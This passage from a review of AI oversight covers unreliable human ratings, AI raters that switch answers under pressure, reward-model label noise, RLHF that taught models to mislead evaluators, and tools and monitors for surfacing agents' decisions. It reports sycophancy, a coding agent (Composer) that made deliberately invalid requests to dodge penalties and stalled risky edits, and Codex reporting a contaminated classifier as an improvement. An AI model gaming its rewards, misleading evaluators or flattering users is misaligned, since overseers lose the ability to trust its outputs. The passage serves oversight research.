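| Objected that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
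| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 (35.5%) |

In one exchange about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", a rater chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the rater praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

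The 42 cases like this show that people can write convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make. Raters' comments may not describe what led to their ratings, so a developer who reads the comments to find out what a reward model is learning could be misled.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless or wrong. The swap happened after the choice, when raters could no longer compare the two answers. The 69 justifications that fitted the original answer suggest that many raters had a reason and remembered it. The 91% is not an error rate for training data, because ordinary rating systems record the original choice unchanged. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards, so some raters may have noticed the swaps without objecting.

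Repeat ratings give more information about how stable the original judgments are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used the same dataset as Chen's team and found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The median rater had differences of at least 15 points in 56% of their pairs, so people with many pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

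Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and less stable ones on unfamiliar questions or matters of value. In many of Wu's pairs, neither answer may have been clearly better, since participants agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time.

### AI raters and flipped labels

Some developers use language models as raters. Wu asked 15 of them to choose between two answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Each model's earlier reply was still in its context, which gave it an advantage over the human raters. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models did significantly worse, but six still almost always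 corrected the claim.

Social pressure had a larger effect. When Wu correctly described a model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This suggests that a developer shouldn't reveal a preferred answer to an AI rater, though several of these models are now old. It doesn't show that AI raters choose badly when nobody argues with them.

Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers after reversing some of the labels. The usual quality check is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the two answers' scores shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in the case of the smaller of two reward models, and when about 33%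 were wrong in the case of the larger one.

The gap between two answers' scores can shrink without changing their ranking. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and one label in six is then reversed at random. A now wins about 77% of the time, and the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still ranks first. Mistakes on close pairs do more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the scores were closest, the reward models lost nearly all useful information, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less damage. Real raters are probably also least reliable on close pairs.

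Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. The reward model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, because adding answers can only raise the highest score. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement. The reward model trained on these labels also tended to score longer answers higher, although the labels contained no preference for length.

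The reversals were artificial, but similar errors can happen by accident. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, affected which answer counted as better in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

### Answers that convinced evaluators

If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training might teach a model to seem right instead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small, now-obsolete models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

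The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they caught wrong outputs, counting unsure evaluators as having caught the error.

| Task and reward | Caught before RLHF | Caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
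| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes to read answers in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator thought to write.

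Later work cast doubt on how much of this was due to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, which meant the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model never received the text, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

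Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, the full texts and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The newer model without the full texts learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

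Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies have to shorten texts during training, and that real raters often don't have time to check a long source. This is a fair defence of studying such conditions, but the conditions are narrower than the original paper suggested. The human results still show that evaluators found the trained models' errors harder to catch. The rerun suggests that a model may learn to answer correctly instead if it and the reward model both have the material they need.

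### When raters prefer agreement

RLHF can also strengthen *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them, if raters prefer answers that confirm their views. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found reward models that favoured agreement, and this bias predicted how the trained models' behaviour would change. Their mathematical analysis also implies that training has little sycophancy to amplify if the original model almost never endorses a false belief.

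In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The model was in public use, so the problem also occurs outside laboratory experiments.

But most raters don't simply reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. In one, HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study differences in values.

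Agreeing with the user is often correct, so cases where the user was wrong are more informative. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

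AI raters can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

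Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training.

### Could weak review reinforce itself?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight could make later training worse. A tired reviewer may approve an agent's plan because its explanation sounds fluent. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs make the next reviewer less likely to look closely, so the approvals the developer collects become even less reliable.

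There is evidence for some links in this chain. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, although the comparison was between different people. Companies also train agents on what users do. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of a post by Cursor, Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version every five hours. Cursor reported that the agent's edits lasted longer and that users sent fewer dissatisfied replies. Better code could explain both changes, but so could less careful users.

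Training on this kind of signal can teach an agent to avoid penalties. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that the company had discarded examples in which its agent, Composer, used a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make deliberately invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because they carried no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor caught both problems and corrected the first by counting invalid requests as failures. In both cases, the agent exploited a scoring rule rather than reviewers' fatigue.

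Wen's experiment provides some evidence for the last link, that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, though the doubts about that experiment still apply. None of these studies followed reviewers and a model through repeated rounds of training. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't test it.

The loop could also have more effect where review is still good. In the savings example, careful raters who weighted soundness as heavily as surface quality would choose the polished answer 50% of the time. If fatigue cut the weight on soundness from 1 to 0.2, they would choose it 69% of the time. A further cut to 0.1 would raise the rate only to 71%.

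### Rewards that don't depend on impressions

Developers can avoid part of this problem by rewarding correctness directly, for example with tests for code or a program that checks mathematical proofs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours bad answers, the check is badly specified.

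However, a wrong program can pass a check that doesn't test for its fault. Wen's programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so it could succeed with a wrong program. The retry code that charges a customer twice would also be rewarded for passing the online shop's tests. Even so, faults in code may be easier for raters to see. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that preference labels for code seemed more consistent than those in other datasets, possibly because missing features and syntax errors stand out.

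When a computer can't check an answer, a model trained as a critic could point out faults before a person rates it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Wu's results suggest that an AI critic might withdraw its criticism under pressure, so developers would need to measure how many faults it helps raters catch.

Careful experts with unlimited time set a better standard, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training. Choosing more consistent raters is cheaper. In a dataset about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters generally judged the requests more harmful. The researchers haven't shown that a model trained on those ratings would behave better.

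Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may matter less as more training uses rewards that a program can check, but say developers still rely on ratings for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Many questions also need both human judgment and automatic checks. A program can calculate that the man's credit card costs him €1,100 a year, but it will reward the right advice only if someone has thought to include the debt in the check.

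## Tools that list an agent's decisions for its user

An automatic check can cover only decisions that someone has thought of, so several research teams have built tools that look for an agent's decisions and show them to its user. In one small study, programmers understood an agent's code better after answering a tool's questions about the design. In another, people reviewing an agent's finished work caught no more wrong answers with a list of the agent's assumptions than without one.

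### Decisions on record

Software teams were writing down their decisions long before they used AI agents. An *architecture decision record* is a short file that a team keeps with its code to explain one choice about the program's design. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes early templates by Tyree and Akerman for recording each decision's reasons, assumptions and consequences, and a lighter version by Nygard. People in the paper's focus group had AI write such records but insisted on judging the reasons themselves.

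Recording a decision doesn't ensure that the code follows it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), researchers had language models check code against recorded decisions. Of the models' 92 errors, 39 involved decisions about infrastructure or deployment, which take specialised knowledge to judge. Another 24 involved broad principles that the models struggled to turn into specific requirements.

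*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns each decision into something a computer can test. In its example, a programmer called Nikos is building a website where researchers submit conference papers and reviewers assess them. He wants to restrict who can see what on each paper's page.

1. Nikos types in his goal, and Aporia shows him a few yes/no questions. One is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" He can open it to see arguments for each answer and the relevant code.
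2. He answers yes. The question reminds him that he also wants to hide authors' names from reviewers, so he adds that as a comment.
3. His answer goes into the *Decision Bank*, a list that he can edit at any time. He can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about, such as letting administrators see everything.
4. Aporia writes a set of tests for the decision. One might log in as a reviewer, open a paper and check that the authors' names are missing.
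5. When Nikos is satisfied with the list, the agent writes the code and runs the tests on it.

An ordinary agent might give Nikos a long plan that includes hiding reviewers' names from authors. The plan describes what the page will hide but not what it will leave visible, so it omits the decision to let reviewers see who wrote each paper. Nikos could approve the plan without noticing that decision.

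### Fourteen programmers and two assistants

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers, six of them professionals. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both assistants used the same model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described its rules, such as who could read a paper's reviews. The researchers then compared the descriptions with the code.

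| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant didn't mention | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Participants were therefore wrong about roughly 0.5 rules per person with Aporia and about 1.3 with Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and the order, the researchers estimated that such mistakes were 79% less likely with Aporia (95% confidence interval 45% to 92%). The difference in unmentioned rules could be due to chance.

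Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, partly because it keeps asking questions and every answer counts as a decision. The accuracy of their descriptions is better evidence, but it measures only whether they knew what their code did. Nikos could describe a rule perfectly even if he had chosen badly or couldn't catch a fault in it.

Participants had to describe the code, which was a kind of review. While filling in the survey, seven began to voice doubts about their work with Claude Code. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The researchers saw no such doubts after participants worked with Aporia, perhaps because they had already thought about the rules.

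The tests were less successful than the list. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests that either assistant produced, although some used the names of Aporia's tests to decide what to try by hand. This weakens the tests as a check on whether the code follows the programmer's decisions. The agents that write the tests and the program are all copies of Claude Code, so they could misread a decision in the same way. The tests would then pass, and a programmer who hadn't read them would have no warning.

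Asking users questions didn't guarantee that they thought about their answers either. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. The same person added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the website held no data about mentoring or funding.

Kasibatla and colleagues chose open-ended tasks with many decisions, and they don't claim that the method suits small, well-defined changes. The retry code that could charge a customer twice was that kind of small change. Asking whether each attempt should use the same payment key would have exposed the fault, but the model would have had to generate that question.

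### Searching finished work for decisions

A programmer can't settle everything in advance, because an agent makes many choices while it works. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second model, called a *monitor*, could find the important ones afterwards. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 cases each:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from the document that describes a program, 484 in all, and leaves the program alone. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the document no longer specifies. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models.
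- *SilentSwap* keeps the document and makes five changes to each program that its existing tests don't detect. For instance, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept answers with a similar meaning. The misplaced payment key would fit well here.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to name the decision that the agent should have raised with the user.

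The evidence for one decision may be scattered through a great deal of material. The FeedbackTrace sessions average about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and the longest has over 326,000. Sun and colleagues therefore organise the material into an *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*. A program builds it by fixed rules, without a language model:

1. It splits code into small pieces such as single statements, and a session into paragraphs of the agent's replies and actions with their results. Each piece keeps a label showing where it came from.
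2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity. In code, a group joins a condition, an operation and a result. In a session, it joins what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. For the clean-up, this would put the request, the deletion and the agent's report side by side.
3. It gathers the groups into larger units, such as a function or a task, and links related units, for example where one function calls another.
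4. For code, it shows the monitor the units that match the task document, along with their immediate neighbours and the original text. For a session, it shows everything arranged by task.

The monitor then has to judge which decisions matter.

### What the scores mean

All the scores run from 0 to 1. For SpecGAP, the main score combines precision (P), the share of the monitor's findings that are right, with recall (R), the share of the removed requirements that it found:

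F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose researchers remove five requirements and a monitor reports ten as missing, three of them correctly. Its precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.4. A partly correct finding gets half credit.

SilentSwap has one score for how closely the lines a monitor cites match the changed lines, and another for whether it explains the changes. The explanation score is 1 if the monitor explains all five changes in a program, 0.5 if it explains four, and 0 if it explains three or fewer. For FeedbackTrace, a monitor earns 1 if it fully identifies the decision, its effect and what the user needs to settle, and 0.5 for a partial match. Two language models graded everything except the cited lines.

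The table gives three of the eight monitors' scores, first with the ordinary material and then with the graph.

| Score | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements found (F1) | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.372 |
| Changed lines located | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.262 → 0.492 |
| Changes explained | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
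| Disputed decision identified | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.415 → 0.480 |

The graph helped most with locating changes, where all eight models improved, and less with understanding them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating changes rose from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for explaining them stayed at 0.598. No model scored above 0.518 on the decisions that users had disputed, with or without the graph.

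These scores are too high in one respect, because the monitors' instructions said that each altered program had exactly five changes and that every session contained a decision worth raising, which nobody would know in practice. On the other hand, today's best models could well do better, because the researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, and newer models have since overtaken most of them.

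### False alarms and missed meaning

In a separate test, three monitors had to say whether a case contained a decision worth raising, and half the cases did. With the graph, Kimi K3 flagged 58% of the cases that contained one and 30% of those that didn't. Without the graph, it flagged 50% and 40%, so the graph improved both rates.

Such decisions may be rarer in ordinary work. If one session in ten contained one, Kimi K3 with the graph would raise 58 correct warnings and 270 false ones over 1,000 sessions. GLM-5.3 would raise 54 correct warnings and 144 false ones. GPT-5.6 Luna would catch 94 of the 100 decisions but raise 756 false warnings. Most of each model's warnings would be false, so users would have good reason to stop reading them.

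Sun and colleagues also traced where these three monitors went wrong when they used the graph. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor always received the evidence but missed or only partly described the decision in more than half the sessions. In the other two parts, the monitors had the evidence in roughly 70–80% of the traced failures. Better searching can't fix failures where the monitor already had the evidence, which resemble a person's unquestioned decisions.

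The researchers then added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together with checklists and rules that prompt the agent to review its work. They ran each of five research tasks once with these additions and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The top-scoring version had 80 extra training examples, and eight of them were altered copies of the examples used to score it. Codex without the additions recommended that version and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. With the additions, Codex found the copies, told the user and kept the original version.

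In another task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Ordinary Codex chose accuracy and explained this assumption only after delivering the result. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the additions, Codex asked the user first. The user also chose accuracy, so the choice was the same, but the user made it.

These cases show how the method could help but not how often it would, because the researchers selected only five tasks and ran each version once. The checklists might have been enough without the graph. The researchers also didn't measure whether people act on a monitor's warnings.

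There is only slight evidence that structure of this kind helps people. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports a study in which ten experienced developers and researchers reviewed agents' changes in three formats. The study team rated the participants' approval judgments adequate in 18 of 20 cases when they had fragments of source code, and in all 20 when a ledger organised and linked the same facts. Adding graph connections to the ledger left the score at 20, which was already the maximum.

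### Showing people the agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants watched or returned to a long record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

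The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 s |
| Short account with links to evidence | 52% | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did worst because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when it contains a wrong price. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much as written rationales persuaded evaluators at MIT Solve.

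For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record. Each requirement was marked with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and participants could click through to the step or screenshot behind it. Assumptions were listed separately. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

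| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, although chance could explain that difference. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the ordinary display. The confidence interval for this increase only just excluded zero, but if the increase is real, it is worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

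The ticks may be partly to blame. They were based on the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". The researchers prepared the lists and highlights by hand, and an automatic version might be less reliable.

The study may understate the benefit in everyday use. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary life.

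### More text, and who chooses it

A busy person can skim a list of decisions too. Kasibatla and colleagues accept this and want designers to make the list readable at a glance. Their participants kept returning to the Decision Bank's short entries but overlooked even the brief summaries above the tests. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people using a display of a coding agent's steps likewise looked up particular steps instead of reading the whole record.

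A user who already has a question, such as which price the agent used for a child, can quickly look up the answer in the list. But a user who assumes the price came from the aquarium's website has no reason to check it unless the list marks it as "estimated".

These tools also need a way to choose which decisions to list. In Aporia, a model chooses the questions, and users can add decisions, but only ones they have thought of. Sun and colleagues based FeedbackTrace on users' objections, which ties importance to what people cared about but leaves out decisions nobody noticed. They also had a model draft an importance label for each disputed decision, and human reviewers kept only 75 of its 100 labels. ForkSCOPE can show where analysts disagree by comparing many analyses of the same data, but a user normally has only one analysis.

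Asking about everything would bring back the fatigue that permission prompts cause. In early trials of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, while too few left them waiting, so the researchers settled on showing five at a time. They also found yes/no questions less tiring than questions that needed a written answer. But people can click "yes" without thinking. Some Magentic-UI users wanted the agent to ask more questions, but preferably all in one interruption.

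Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't settle which decisions justify interrupting the user. One simple rule would be to ask when guessing would waste more time, on average, than asking. If answering takes a minute and undoing a wrong guess takes two hours, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 1 in 120 chance that the user would disagree. But the agent has to estimate that chance, and the rule doesn't account for the possibility that a user who has answered 50 easy questions may not read the one that matters.

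### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help but argue that they can't be enough. No screen can cure the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise that a reviewer lacks. Their proposals therefore include changes to the reviewer's job:

- *Deliberate friction* makes reviewers think before they approve. They might record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say which assumption their approval rests on.
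- *Planted errors* test whether reviewers are still catching faults.
- *Breaks and rotation* move people to other work before they tire, and shifts divide a long task among several reviewers.
- *Skill upkeep* has people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Friction has the most direct evidence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive.

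People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although they were less effective, so a company that relied on its staff's preferences could choose the less effective option. The experiment tested plans for writing, not an agent that edits files or spends money, so its result may not carry over to a coding session. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people, in which three versions of friction failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

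Mitchell and colleagues also propose requiring approval before a consequential action. Coding agents already do this with permission prompts. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands anyway, so stopping the agent is evidently not enough to make its user think. Hossain's experiment suggests that what the prompt shows matters.

Anthropic's experiment was a test with planted errors, so such tests can measure the share of errors people catch. Nobody has shown that regular tests keep people who supervise agents alert. An interview gives some reason for hope. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check. The interviews couldn't show how long such alertness lasts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these tests are also workplace surveillance,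 which an employer could use to judge performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on passing the test.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into fatigue and automation when they discuss rotation and breaks, but they report no trial of either with people who oversee AI agents. Neither measure is likely to be enough alone, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

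The evidence on maintaining skills is more about the problem than the remedy. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent's users did better on the first task, but they understood their code less and were no better at extending it. Participants still preferred the agent. These results are a reason to do some work without AI help, but they don't show how much practice a reviewer needs or whether practice would help them catch an agent's mistakes.

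Mitchell and colleagues also suggest training reviewers to notice when their attention slips. But some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already knew they weren't checking properly. "It is more of a discipline problem," one said. Training may do little for such a person. Rotation and planted errors don't depend on a reviewer's self-control. Neither does another proposal, to give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. That would rule out the common arrangement in which a developer asks an agent for a code change and then approves it alone.
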